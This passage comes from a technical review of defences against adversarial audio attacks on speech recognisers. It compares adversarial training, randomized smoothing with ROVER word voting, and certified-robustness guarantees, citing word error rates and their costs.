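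TransferBreaker has a similar setting, the weight on the loss for perturbed audio. Nafez and colleagues normally set it to 4 and also tried 2 and 6 on Polish. Raising it from 2 to 4 increased Whisper-Medium's clean WER from 11.5% to 12.0% and lowered its WER under the transfer attack from 25.9% to 24.2%. Raising it again to 6 increased clean WER to 13.2% without improving WER under attack (24.8%). The results for wav2vec 2.0 followed the same pattern.

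Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy* that clean accuracy can fall even when the features do not conflict. They study a linear regression problem in which one set of weights predicts clean and perturbed inputs perfectly. Training on perturbed examples with correct labels can still raise the clean error, because a limited sample is not enough to determine those weights. In their setting, extra unlabelled examples remove this increase in error.

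Human hearing somewhat supports this view. The attacked recordings in the *TransferBreaker* tests scored as almost fully intelligible on an automatic measure. If people can understand both versions of a recording, a system that transcribes both well should be possible in principle, though it may need far more data or a different design.

Nafez and colleagues attribute the clean penalty to the standard method's broad objective, which reduces the model's sensitivity in every direction at once. Their results partly support this. The average clean penalty shrank as the set of training perturbations narrowed, from 4.6 points for the standard method to 2.9 for TransferBreaker and 2.3 for a simpler version that uses only public-model perturbations. But the simpler version was also about eight points worse than the standard method in the white-box test, so part of its lower penalty reflects weaker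 protection. The averages exclude Whisper Large v3 Turbo, which they did not test with the simpler version.

Comparing TransferBreaker with the standard method is more informative, because their white-box results never differed by more than 0.6 points. In those four combinations, TransferBreaker's clean WER was 0.5 to 2.5 points lower. The standard method made more errors on clean speech without being measurably more robust, which is hard to explain by an unavoidable conflict between features.

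The penalty on internal representations, another component of TransferBreaker, had mixed effects on clean WER. For Whisper-Medium, adding it lowered clean WER by 0.8 points in all three languages and WER under the transfer attack by 4.2 to 4.7 points. For wav2vec 2.0, it lowered WER under attack by about two points but raised clean WER by about half a point.

Insufficient training explains little of the lost accuracy. When Nafez and colleagues doubled standard adversarial fine-tuning on Polish from four passes to eight, clean WER fell from 12.9% to 12.5% for Whisper-Medium and from 17.3% to 17.0% for wav2vec 2.0. Ordinary fine-tuning had reached 9.6% and 12.2% in four passes. The extra passes therefore recovered 0.4 of the 3.3 points that Whisper-Medium had lost, and 0.3 of the 5.1 for wav2vec 2.0.

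The evidence on model size is weaker. The smallest model, wav2vec 2.0 with about 300 million parameters, had the largest penalty, as expected if limited capacity causes the penalty. But the largest, MMS with about a billion, had a larger penalty than the two Whisper models, which have about 800 million each. These models also differ in design and pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity. Training several sizes of one model in the same way would be a cleaner test.

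A shortage of data does not obviously explain the penalty either. For Whisper-Medium, the Finnish and Vietnamese penalties of 1.8 and 1.4 points were smaller than those for Polish and Portuguese, which had about twelve times as much speech. But the languages differ in other ways, and with so little data, ordinary fine-tuning had also improved Finnish and Vietnamese less. Nafez and colleagues increased the Polish data to 1,000 hours only for ordinary fine-tuning. Doing the same for adversarial training would show whether the penalty shrinks with more speech.

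TransferBreaker avoided about a third of the standard method's average penalty, or 1.4 of 3.9 points. The cause of the remaining 2.5 points has not been established, and research on images gives little reason to expect them to disappear soon. According to figures cited by Nafez and colleagues, the best ordinary models correctly classify 87.8% of clean images on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best robust models correctly classify 77.0% of clean images and 57.7% under attack, so their clean error rate is nearly double, at about 23% rather than 12%.

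### Cases where errors fell

Some speech studies found that training on adversarial examples reduced errors on unattacked recordings. In the 2018 experiments by Sun and colleagues, most of the improvement on the Aurora-4 benchmark came from the hardest recordings.

| Aurora-4 test subset | Utterances | Ordinary training | With adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 330 | 3.21 | 3.51 |
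| Added noise | 1,980 | 6.08 | 5.84 |
| Different microphone | 330 | 6.41 | 5.79 |
| Noise and different microphone | 1,980 | 18.11 | 14.75 |

Clean recordings make up only one utterance in fourteen, so they hardly affect the average. On those 330 utterances, WER rose by three errors per thousand words, which is too little to establish that adversarial training harms accuracy on clean speech, but the results do not show a gain either. On CHiME-4, which includes real recordings from buses, cafés, streets and pedestrian areas, WER fell from 30.55% to 28.82%.

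When Sun and colleagues added a teacher model trained on clean speech, training with adversarial examples raised WER on the clean subset from 2.86% to 3.08%. Random changes of the same size raised it to 3.62% and helped less with noise. These perturbations changed the sound features inside an older kind of recogniser, not the waveform.

Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) also tested their models under attack in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*. They used TEDLIUM, a collection of recorded talks, and a recogniser that combines CTC with a decoder that outputs text one piece at a time. Their best model had a WER of 16.5% on the ordinary test set, compared with 18.3% for the best baseline result. On adversarial examples, WER fell from about 90% to between 57% and 65%, depending on the training and decoding settings.

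The adversarially trained models were also smaller than the baseline. They had 14 million parameters, while the baseline, a published model, had 50 million. Kürzinger and colleagues did not train the smaller model without adversarial examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Some or all of the improvement may come from the smaller size, since a smaller network may have generalised better from only about 200 hours of speech.

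Kürzinger and colleagues used very little adversarial training. They trained normally for five passes through the data, then added perturbed copies to 5% of the batches for five more. Nafez and colleagues used perturbed audio at every step. A small amount of adversarial training may act mainly as regularisation, which discourages the network from fitting accidental details of its training data. This could improve accuracy on clean audio without giving much protection against an attack with many steps. Kürzinger and colleagues tested only single-step attacks on the sound features.

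*MetaCORA* (2026) combines adversarial and contrastive training with a learned curriculum, and reports a lower word error rate than standard fine-tuning of Whisper. Removing any component made the results worse, so the improvement is not due to adversarial training alone.

In a Mandarin experiment in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, adversarially trained models made fewer errors on clean speech, but this may be because they had more training data. Clean CER was 6.29% for an undefended Whisper-small model and between 5.22% and 5.87% for four adversarially trained versions. The defended models were trained on the main training set, whereas the undefended one appears to have been trained on the smaller development set. In the study's English tests, the defended models were worse on clean speech, with WERs of 5.70% to 5.86% against 4.75% for the undefended model.

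These studies make it plausible that adversarial examples can help when the recordings are difficult or when the examples are used in small amounts. None of them shows a model that gained strong protection without losing accuracy on clean speech.

### Noise and telephone audio

"Clean" speech in these experiments means speech that has not been attacked, but real recordings often have other problems. Nafez and colleagues tested their Polish models with babble (many people talking at once) at an SNR of 15 dB. They also passed the test recordings through AMR-NB, a codec for mobile phone calls, at a low bit rate of 6.7 kilobits per second. The table gives WER in per cent.

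| Model and training | No distortion | Babble | Telephone codec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Medium, ordinary | 9.6 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| Whisper-Medium, TransferBreaker | 12.0 | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0, ordinary | 12.2 | 22.6 | 29.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0, TransferBreaker | 16.8 | 20.7 | 25.1 |
| MMS, ordinary | 8.9 | 15.6 | 20.1 |
| MMS, TransferBreaker | 10.7 | 14.1 | 17.2 |

In five of the six comparisons on distorted audio, the TransferBreaker model made fewer errors than the ordinary one, even with no attack. The exception was Whisper-Medium with babble, where the two models' error rates were almost equal. A service that transcribes phone calls might therefore see no increase in errors. For a mixture of undistorted and telephone recordings like these, TransferBreaker would lower the overall WER once telephone audio made up a little over half of the total for Whisper-Medium and wav2vec 2.0,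 or about 40% for MMS.

These results cover two distortions in one language. Nafez and colleagues also did not compare TransferBreaker with a model trained on noisy or telephone-coded speech, which a team not worried about attackers would naturally choose.

A speech recognition model that handles noise well can still be vulnerable to adversarial attack, so it needs a separate test for each. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) tested public models on both. Whisper and NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet were the most robust to ordinary distortions, but Canary and Parakeet were highly vulnerable to perturbations computed for individual utterances. The wav2vec models were mediocre on ordinary distortions but more robust to these attacks.

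### Attacks outside the training set

Adversarial training protects mainly against perturbations that resemble those in training. In TransferBreaker, Nafez and colleagues trained models at 22 dB and found them still robust to transfer attacks between 17 and 37 dB, so the protection extended to some variation in loudness. All of these attacks add a small signal directly to the waveform.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* tests a different kind of attack. A neural network converts the speech into a sequence of features that describe its sounds, and the attack alters those features slightly. A vocoder, a network that generates audio from features, then rebuilds the recording. The result can differ from the original throughout the waveform and still sound like speech. The attack was computed only on the undefended, public Whisper-small model, so the attacker didn't need to know anything about the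 defences.

The table shows English WER for Whisper-small without a defence and the range across four kinds of adversarial training.

| Test audio | No defence | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.75 | 5.70–5.86 |
| Standard PGD attack | 61.06 | 8.13–9.80 |
| Strongest earlier attack on the defended models | 78.84 | 30.29–39.14 |
| Feature-based attack | 75.43 | 67.23–71.26 |

All four defences kept WER under 10% against the PGD attack and raised WER on clean speech by about one point. Against the feature-based attack, however, they reduced WER by only 4 to 8 points. The feature-based attack also affected other undefended models to a lesser degree, with a WER of 53% for a large Whisper model and 42% for a wav2vec 2.0 model.

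The feature-based attack may be louder than the others, because its limit applies to the features rather than the waveform, and a small change in the features may be a large one in decibels. The vocoder may also cause some errors by itself. The main comparison has no results for speech that the vocoder rebuilt without an attack, which would separate the two effects. Even so, the defences reduced WER so little that their good results against PGD clearly do not extend to this attack.

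Also training on feature-based perturbations might close the gap, but it would require more computation because every attack step would have to pass through both the vocoder and the recogniser. It would also widen the set of perturbations the model has to resist, and in the *TransferBreaker* experiments, models trained to resist wider sets made more errors on clean speech.

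## Randomized smoothing and its cost at every transcription

Adversarial training changes the model's weights. Randomized smoothing leaves the weights alone and changes how the software runs the finished model. It processes each recording in three steps:

1. Make N copies of the recording x and add fresh random noise to each, so that copy i becomes x + ε_i. Each number in ε_i comes from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ.
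2. Transcribe every copy separately.
3. Combine the N transcripts into one.

Users never hear the noise, because the software adds it only to its own copies of the recording. The noise is usually louder than the attacker's perturbation. Suppose the speech in a recording has an average amplitude of 0.1, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Noise with σ = 0.01 then gives an SNR of 20 dB. An adversarial perturbation with an SNR of 30 dB has only about a third of that noise's amplitude.

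Recognisers tolerate random noise much better than adversarial perturbations of the same size, because a random change is rarely in a direction that harms the model. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested both on Whisper base, a small version of OpenAI's recogniser. White noise as strong as the speech raised the model's WER to 77.9%, while an adversarial perturbation with less than 2% of the speech's amplitude raised it to 90.3%.

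Smoothing exploits this difference. A perturbation shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the spread of the noise, the recogniser receives much the same range of inputs as without the attack, so the combined output should change little. This reasoning can give a formal guarantee, but only with far more copies than anyone uses in practice, so the results below are measurements and not proofs.

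### From labels to sentences

Smoothing began with classifiers, whose outputs are easy to combine. If 80 of 100 noisy copies of a photograph are classified as "cat", 15 as "dog" and five as "fox", the answer is "cat". An attacker has to change dozens of those results to change the answer.

Counting whole transcripts in the same way does not work. Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically give 100 different transcripts, so each transcript gets one vote. For example, if a recogniser gets each word right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it transcribes a 20-word sentence perfectly only 12% of the time (0.9^20). The other 88% of transcripts contain errors, and two of them match only if they have the same errors in the same places.

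Olivier and Raj therefore voted on words, using an older procedure called ROVER (recognizer output voting error reduction). Fiscus, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, introduced ROVER in *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates* to merge the outputs of several different recognisers. The merged transcript often had fewer errors than any of the originals.

ROVER aligns the transcripts before it counts votes. Suppose someone says "please send the report to Anna on Monday", and three noisy copies produce these transcripts:

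- please send the report to Hannah on Monday
- please sent the report to Anna Monday
- please send a report to Anna on Monday

All three transcripts are wrong and no two match, so a vote on whole sentences has no winner. ROVER treats the first transcript as a row of eight slots and aligns the second with it using as few replacements, insertions and deletions as possible, the same operations that WER counts. The second transcript has no "on", so ROVER records an empty entry there. Otherwise "Monday" would line up with "on" and the vote at the end of the sentence would go wrong. ROVER aligns the third transcript in the same way, then takes the most common entry in each slot.

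| Slot | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | please | please | please | please |
| 2 | send | sent | send | send |
| 3 | the | the | a | the |
| 4 | report | report | report | report |
| 5 | to | to | to | to |
| 6 | Hannah | Anna | Anna | Anna |
| 7 | on | (empty) | on | on |
| 8 | Monday | Monday | Monday | Monday |

The three transcripts contain four errors in 24 words, and the result contains none because no two transcripts share an error. If two had contained "Hannah", the result would have contained the wrong name.

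An empty entry can also win the vote for a slot, which helps with models like Whisper that sometimes repeat themselves in a loop. If one copy produces 30 extra words and the others produce none, the empty entries win those slots and the extra words are removed.

Olivier and Raj also tried weighting each word's vote by the recogniser's confidence in it. This brought no improvement, so they counted every vote equally.

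### Clean error rates with smoothing

In 2021, Olivier and Raj tested smoothing on DeepSpeech2 and on a Transformer, a newer encoder-decoder model. They used noise levels of σ = 0.01 and 0.02 and combined 16 transcripts in most experiments. Neither recogniser is close to the current state of the art, so the figures are a better guide to how smoothing behaves than to a modern service's error rates.

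The method depends on the recogniser transcribing accurately despite the added noise. Olivier and Raj tried two ways to help it. In noise training, the model trains on recordings with random noise of the same level. Speech enhancement needs no retraining. Before the audio reaches the recogniser, a filter estimates how much of the sound at each frequency is noise and turns down the frequencies where noise dominates.

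The table shows clean WER in per cent on the full LibriSpeech clean test set.

| Recogniser | No defence | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2 with noise training | 9.7 | 9 | 12 |
| DeepSpeech2 without noise training | 9.7 | 14 | 26 |
| Transformer | 5.7 | 8.1 | 15 |

With noise training, smoothing at the lower noise level did not increase DeepSpeech2's errors on clean audio. Doubling the noise level added about 2.3 points to the undefended word error rate (WER). Without noise training, the same two noise levels added 4 and 16 points. The Transformer started with fewer errors, but its relative increase was larger. Its WER rose by about 40% at the lower noise level and more than doubled at the higher one.

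### Error rates under attack

Olivier and Raj ran their attacks on only 100 utterances from the test set, and the next table covers only those. Its clean WERs therefore differ from the full-set results. Undefended DeepSpeech2, for example, had a clean WER of 8% on the 100 utterances and 9.7% on the full set. The middle columns give WER under untargeted PGD attacks, from the faintest to the loudest. The last column gives the average SNR of the perturbation in the Carlini and Wagner targeted attack, which has no fixed size limit and searches for a faint perturbation that produces the attacker's text. Each defended version combined 16 transcripts.

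| DeepSpeech2 version | Clean | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | Targeted attack: SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8 | 63 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 27 dB |
| Noise training, σ = 0.01 | 9 | 31 | 43 | 59 | 81 | 14 dB |
| Noise training, σ = 0.02 | 14 | 34 | 46 | 60 | 77 | 8 dB |
| Enhancement, σ = 0.01 | 20 | 34 | 46 | 60 | 70 | 10 dB |
| Enhancement, σ = 0.02 | 36 | 40 | 46 | 56 | 71 | 5 dB |

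With noise training and σ = 0.01, smoothing roughly halved the WER under the 35 and 30 dB attacks and raised it by one point on clean speech. At 30 dB, more than two words in five were still wrong. Doubling σ added another five points on clean speech and reduced WER under untargeted attacks only at 20 dB, by four points. The lower noise level is the better choice for a team worried mainly about faint untargeted attacks.

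Targeted attacks needed louder perturbations as the noise level increased. The perturbation had to be about 4.5% of the speech's amplitude against the undefended model, 20% with noise training at σ = 0.01 and 40% at σ = 0.02. The attacks still worked, as the WER measured against the attacker's text was only 8% at the lower noise level and 6% at the higher one. Because smoothing made these attacks easy to hear, it helps if a person is likely to notice the noise and act on it, but it gives little protection to a website that transcribes uploads automatically.

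### What the extra passes contribute

Olivier and Raj also tested versions that transcribed a single noisy copy. The next table compares them with the 16-copy versions on the same 100 utterances. Each cell gives the WER with one copy, then with 16.

| DeepSpeech2 version | Clean | Under attack at 30 dB |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.01, noise only | 34 → 29 | 66 → 64 |
| σ = 0.01, enhancement | 23 → 20 | 45 → 46 |
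| σ = 0.01, noise training | 11 → 9 | 46 → 43 |
| σ = 0.02, noise only | 72 → 62 | 82 → 77 |
| σ = 0.02, enhancement | 41 → 36 | 55 → 46 |
| σ = 0.02, noise training | 19 → 14 | 46 → 46 |

Most of the protection came from adding noise once to a model that could still transcribe noisy audio. With noise training and σ = 0.01, the fifteen extra passes lowered clean WER by two points and WER under attack by three. If the 100 utterances average about 20 words each, two points is about 40 of roughly 2,000 words. The gain in clean accuracy is more convincing than the gain under attack, because it appears in all six rows and grows with the noise level.

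The vote helps less than it would if the copies made their errors independently. At σ = 0.01 without noise training or enhancement, a single copy had a clean WER of 34%. With independent errors, a vote among 16 copies would leave at most about 14% of the words wrong, even if all the incorrect copies agreed on the same wrong word and won every tie. The measured figure was 29%. WER also counts added words, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large. The copies must often fail on the same words, probably the quiet or unusual ones. Fiscus designed ROVER for recognisers built in different ways, whose errors overlap less than those of the single recogniser that smoothing runs 16 times.

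These results suggest choosing N by its effect on WER for clean speech. A team could start with one pass through a noise-trained model, then add passes only while they lower clean WER enough to justify the extra computation.

### Attackers who average out the noise

Fresh noise changes the gradient each time the attacker computes it, so ordinary PGD can fail against smoothing even when a harmful perturbation exists. Olivier and Raj therefore used an adaptive attack in all their main tests. At each step, the attack added 16 different random noises to the recording, computed a gradient for each, and followed the average:

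(1/16) · Σ_i ∇_δ L( f(x + δ + ε_i), y )

To measure how much adapting the attack mattered, they also ran the ordinary attack on one of the defended models. The ordinary attack produced a WER of 29% at 35 dB, 39% at 30 dB and 54% at 25 dB, while the adaptive attack produced 34%, 46% and 60%. Testing with the ordinary attack alone would have understated the WER by five to seven points. The paper is inconsistent about which model this was. The text gives σ = 0.01 and the table σ = 0.02, both with noise training, but the adaptive results are identical to those listed elsewhere for speech enhancement at σ = 0.01.

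Averaging also increases the attacker's computing time. In the 2022 experiments, Olivier and Raj needed two minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to run 200 PGD steps against the undefended Whisper medium model for a typical utterance. With 16 gradients per step computed one after another, the same attack would take about half an hour. The extra time would hinder an attacker who wanted to alter thousands of recordings, but not one who wanted to alter a single recording. Averaging over more than 16 copies could also give the attacker a more accurate gradient, so the 2021 results may not be the worst case.

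The argument for smoothing applies only when the attacker adds a signal that is small compared with the noise. It doesn't cover louder attacks or those constructed differently, such as the feature-based attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which can change the whole waveform.

### The running cost

Sixteen copies of an utterance require 16 passes through the recogniser, but a GPU can process several inputs at once. Olivier and Raj point out that 16 copies usually fit into one batch. If the GPU would otherwise be partly idle, the user may wait only slightly longer than for a single pass.

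Batching shortens the wait without reducing the number of calculations. A busy service already fills its batches with recordings from different users, so 16 copies of one recording displace 15 others. Short recordings add to the waste because Whisper pads them to 30 seconds. Transcribing a five-second voice command with 16 copies would require the GPU to process 480 seconds of mostly silent audio.

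The choice of recogniser can matter as much as the number of copies. At the speeds Srivastav and colleagues measured, Parakeet CTC 1.1B could make sixteen passes and still transcribe about 170 seconds of audio per second of computing, excluding the time needed for the vote. Whisper Large v3 transcribes 146 seconds with one pass, at almost the same error rate.

The vote takes time as well. Olivier and Raj found that ROVER's running time grows faster than the number of transcripts. This is probably because it has to align each new transcript with everything it has already merged. As a rough model, suppose that aligning a new transcript takes one unit of work for each transcript already in the set. Merging N transcripts then takes:

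1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) = N(N − 1) / 2

For 16 transcripts this is 120 units of work, and for 50 it is 1,225, about ten times as much. The real growth may be slower, because matching words share an entry.

The version of ROVER that Olivier and Raj used to vote among transcripts does not run on a GPU, so a faster graphics card would not speed up the vote. They considered using more than 50 transcripts impractical, and the public software does not allow it by default. They used 16 in most experiments because the voting time was negligible at that number and more transcripts might have lowered WER only slightly.

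Smoothing can also produce different transcripts of the same recording, because the noise differs each time. This is awkward for a court or a call centre that needs to reproduce a result. Reusing the same random numbers would solve this, but an attacker who learned them could compute a perturbation for that exact noise.

### Smoothing with a single pass

Transcribing a single noisy copy avoids both the extra passes and the vote. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) tested this method on DeepSpeech2 and on a Transformer built with the Espresso toolkit. They trained both models on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech and tested them on 100 utterances with σ = 0.01. Noise at σ = 0.001 had little effect, and noise at σ = 0.1 raised WER on clean speech to at least 70%.

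The two PGD columns in the table below give WER against the speaker's words, with different limits on how far the attack could change each number in the recording. The last column gives WER against the attacker's text under Qin and colleagues' frequency-masking attack, so higher is better for the defender.

| Recogniser and defence | Clean | PGD, limit 0.001 | PGD, limit 0.01 | WER against the attacker's text |
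|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2, no defence | 10.9 | 46.4 | 97.5 | 5.1 |
| DeepSpeech2, one noisy pass | 20.9 | 31.3 | 90.6 | 80.1 |
| DeepSpeech2, one noisy pass and noise training | 14.7 | 32.3 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Espresso, no defence | 4.4 | 7.9 | 22.6 | 4.0 |
| Espresso, one noisy pass | 11.9 | 11.7 | 33.3 | 24.7 |
| Espresso, one noisy pass and noise training | 5.6 | 6.6 | 15.9 | 26.4 |

Without noise training, the noise added by smoothing caused more errors in the Espresso model than it prevented, even under both PGD attacks. With noise training, smoothing raised the model's WER on clean speech by 1.2 points but lowered it under the stronger PGD attack from 22.6% to 15.9%. DeepSpeech2's WER rose 3.8 points on clean speech and fell about 14 points under the weaker PGD attack, though noise training alone did slightly better on both.

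The targeted attack rarely made the smoothed DeepSpeech2 output the attacker's chosen words, but it still ruined the transcript. WER against the speaker's words stayed between 97% and 103% for both recognisers, with or without smoothing. The smoothed Espresso still output the attacker's text with only about one error for every four words.

These results probably overstate how well the defence works, because the PGD attack had only seven steps and Żelasko and colleagues do not describe averaging gradients over the noise. Like the 16-pass experiments, the results show that smoothing a model without noise training makes it much less accurate on clean speech.

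### Whisper and more recent work

Whisper tolerates noise much better than DeepSpeech2, so it might not need training on noisy audio. Olivier and Raj briefly tested this in 2022 on Whisper base, using LibriSpeech recordings and PGD attacks. The table gives WER in per cent.

| Whisper base | Clean | Attack at 40 dB | Attack at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.4 | 80.4 | 90.3 |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6 | 21.4 | 35.6 |
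| σ = 0.03 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 |

At σ = 0.02, smoothing removed more than half of the errors under attack but nearly tripled the errors on clean speech. The higher noise level gave worse results in every column. Olivier and Raj do not state how many copies they combined or whether the attack averaged its gradients, so these figures are harder to interpret than those from 2021.

A larger Whisper model would probably lose less clean accuracy with smoothing. When white noise was as strong as the speech, WER fell steadily with model size, from 77.9% for the base model to 32.6% for the large one. Olivier and Raj suggested that larger models might improve the results, but did not test smoothing on them.

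The same computing could instead run a larger model. Whisper large has about 21 times as many parameters as Whisper base, so one pass through it takes very roughly as much computation as sixteen passes through the base model, or somewhat more. With no defence, the large model had a WER of 1.6% on clean speech and 45.3% under the 35 dB attack. The smoothed base model's WER was about ten points lower under attack and eight points higher on clean speech. Unless attacks are common, most users would be better off with the large model.

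No one appears to have published a repeat of these tests on a Whisper-class model from 2025 or 2026. Nafez and colleagues compared TransferBreaker with two methods of cleaning the audio, but not with smoothing, so the two main defences in this field still haven't been compared directly on the same modern recogniser.

Recent smoothing research has looked at tasks other than transcription. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) applies smoothing to the compressed form of the audio inside voice assistants that can listen and talk at the same time. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) shows that adding noise to the waveform protects against a different set of changes than adding it to computed sound features, even when the reported numbers look alike. A team that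 smooths Whisper's spectrogram instead of the recording therefore can't assume that the waveform results apply.

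## The price of a provable guarantee

The error rates in the smoothing experiments depend on the attack used, and a better attack might raise them. A certificate, by contrast, is a statistical guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size changes the output by more than a stated amount, whatever method the attacker uses. Olivier and Raj proved in 2021 that randomized smoothing can give such a guarantee for transcripts, but they considered it infeasible in practice because it would take tens of thousands of passes through the recogniser for each recording.

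### The guarantee for a transcript

The guarantee starts from a chosen sentence and a chosen limit on WER, say 10%. Let p be the probability that the recogniser's transcript stays within that limit of the sentence when the software adds Gaussian noise to the recording. If p is above one half, the noisy transcript will also stay within the limit more often than not after an attacker adds any perturbation δ with:

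‖δ‖ < R, where R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is again the standard deviation of the noise, and ‖δ‖, the norm of the perturbation, is the overall amplitude used in the definition of SNR. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Half of the distribution lies below 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and a recogniser that meets the limit only half the time gets no guarantee. About 93.3% lies below 1.5, so a recogniser that meets the limit 93.3% of the time with σ = 0.02 has a radius R of 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.03.

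The proof turns transcription into a yes-or-no question:

1. Define a classifier that runs the recogniser on a recording and answers "yes" if the transcript is within the WER limit of the chosen sentence, and "no" otherwise. The recogniser can have any design.
2. Apply a result that Cohen and others proved for smoothed classifiers in 2019. Of all the classifiers that answer "yes" with probability p on noisy copies of a recording, the easiest to change has a flat boundary between its "yes" and "no" regions. The recording lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from that boundary.
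3. A perturbation aimed straight at the boundary lowers the probability of "yes" to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This reaches one half when ‖δ‖ equals R. For any other classifier with the same p, the probability falls no faster.

In the example above, a perturbation with a norm of 0.02 could lower the probability from 93.3% to 69%, but no further.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. The proposition covers a single noisy transcript, not the combined result of several that a smoothed service outputs. Near the edge of the radius, almost half of the noisy transcripts could break the limit. WER also ignores meaning, so a limit of two errors in 20 words would allow the recogniser to drop the "not" from "do not transfer the money".

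### From passes to decibels

Nobody knows p exactly, so the software has to estimate it by transcribing many noisy copies. In the best case, all n transcripts are within the limit. If the true probability is p, this happens with probability pⁿ. To be 99.9% confident, the defender rules out every value of p that would produce such a run less than once in a thousand times. The lowest remaining value is:

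p = 0.001^(1/n)

The table applies this formula to an illustrative ten-second recording, so its values are calculated rather than measured. At 16,000 numbers per second, the recording has 160,000. If the speech has a root-mean-square level of 0.06, its norm is √160,000 × 0.06 = 24. With σ = 0.02, the speech is 9.5 dB louder than the noise, which is within the 7 to 11 dB that Olivier and Raj report for this noise level. The last column converts R into the SNR of the loudest perturbation that the certificate covers.

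| Noisy passes, all within the limit | Lowest p | R | SNR covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.649 | 0.008 | 70 dB |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.030 | 58 dB |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.049 | 54 dB |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.064 | 51 dB |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.076 | 50 dB |

Researchers usually test attacks at around 27 to 30 dB. A 30 dB perturbation of this recording has a norm of 0.76, ten times the radius after 100,000 passes. More passes would hardly help, since going from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the radius by only about 55%. Reaching 30 dB at this noise level would take at least 10^300 passes.

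Louder noise directly increases the certified radius but makes the speech harder to transcribe. With 100,000 agreeing passes, certifying 30 dB would require noise with a σ of about 0.2, more than three times the level of the speech. In Olivier and Raj's 2022 tests, even Whisper large got about a third of the words wrong when the noise was as strong as the speech. Noise of that strength would certify about 40 dB, and only if every pass stayed within the limit.

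The certified perturbation is so faint because the recording contains so many samples. The noise has a norm of about 8, over a hundred times the certified radius, but it spreads across 160,000 directions, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 in each. An attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation in the most harmful direction. The certificate therefore covers louder perturbations, relative to the speech, when the recording is shorter. With 100,000 agreeing passes, it would cover perturbations about 40 dB quieter than the speech for a one-second voice command and 55 dB quieter for a 30-second recording.

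Proving robustness takes a lot of computation even for these small radii. At the speeds listed on the Open ASR Leaderboard, 100,000 passes over one hour of speech would take about 685 GPU-hours with Whisper Large v3 and 37 with Parakeet CTC 1.1B. Running the passes in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the GPU-hours.

Some certificates do not need random sampling. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values that each input number could take under attack and calculates the resulting range at every layer of the network. If the final range allows only one answer, no permitted perturbation can change that answer. According to *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), this typically takes only one pass, but it needs too much time and memory to be feasible for complex models or inputs with many dimensions. Another approach limits how quickly the network's output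 can change as its input changes. It can be ten times faster than smoothing, but it works with fewer network designs and often certifies smaller perturbations. Smoothing works with almost any existing model, which makes it the natural candidate for a large speech recogniser despite the many passes it needs.

### Why a speaker's name is easier to certify than a sentence

A speaker recognition system identifies who is talking, so its answer can be a single name from a list. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025) adapted smoothing certificates from images to this task in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*. They demonstrated the certificates for several models on VoxCeleb 1 and 2, two collections of recorded voices. Their method also covers few-shot recognition, in which the system has only a few examples of each voice.

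Recording length affects these certificates too, but noisy copies can easily agree on a name. A sentence offers many more chances to disagree. Suppose that noise with σ = 0.02 leaves a speaker recogniser right 99% of the time, and a speech recogniser right on each word 99% of the time, independently of the others. With unlimited passes to establish these probabilities, the radii would be:

| Requirement for each noisy copy | p | R |
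|---|---|---|
| Correct speaker | 0.990 | 0.047 |
| All 20 words correct | 0.818 | 0.018 |
| At least 18 of 20 words correct | 0.999 | 0.062 |

Allowing two wrong words more than triples the certified radius for the sentence but weakens the guarantee about the transcript. Comparing two certificates for speech recognition therefore requires both the radius and the word error rate (WER) limit.

Real recognisers are further from perfect agreement. In Olivier and Raj's experiments, a single noisy pass through the noise-trained DeepSpeech2 at σ = 0.02 had a clean WER of 19%. If those errors were independent replacements in a 20-word sentence, about 35 of 100,000 noisy transcripts would have more than half their words wrong. The radius at a 50% limit would still be about 0.065, but few users would value a guarantee that permits ten errors in 20 words.

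### Certified and still under attack

*Position* argues that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. Cullen and his co-authors, from the University of Melbourne and an Australian defence research group, accept the mathematics but object to how people interpret it.

A certificate measures how far an input is from the nearest input with a different answer, but not whether the current answer is right. A recogniser that turned every recording into the same sentence would receive a certificate for all of them. In laboratory tests, researchers know the right answers and can discard certificates for wrong ones, but a deployed recogniser has no true transcript to compare with. It can only certify its own output, whether or not it is correct.

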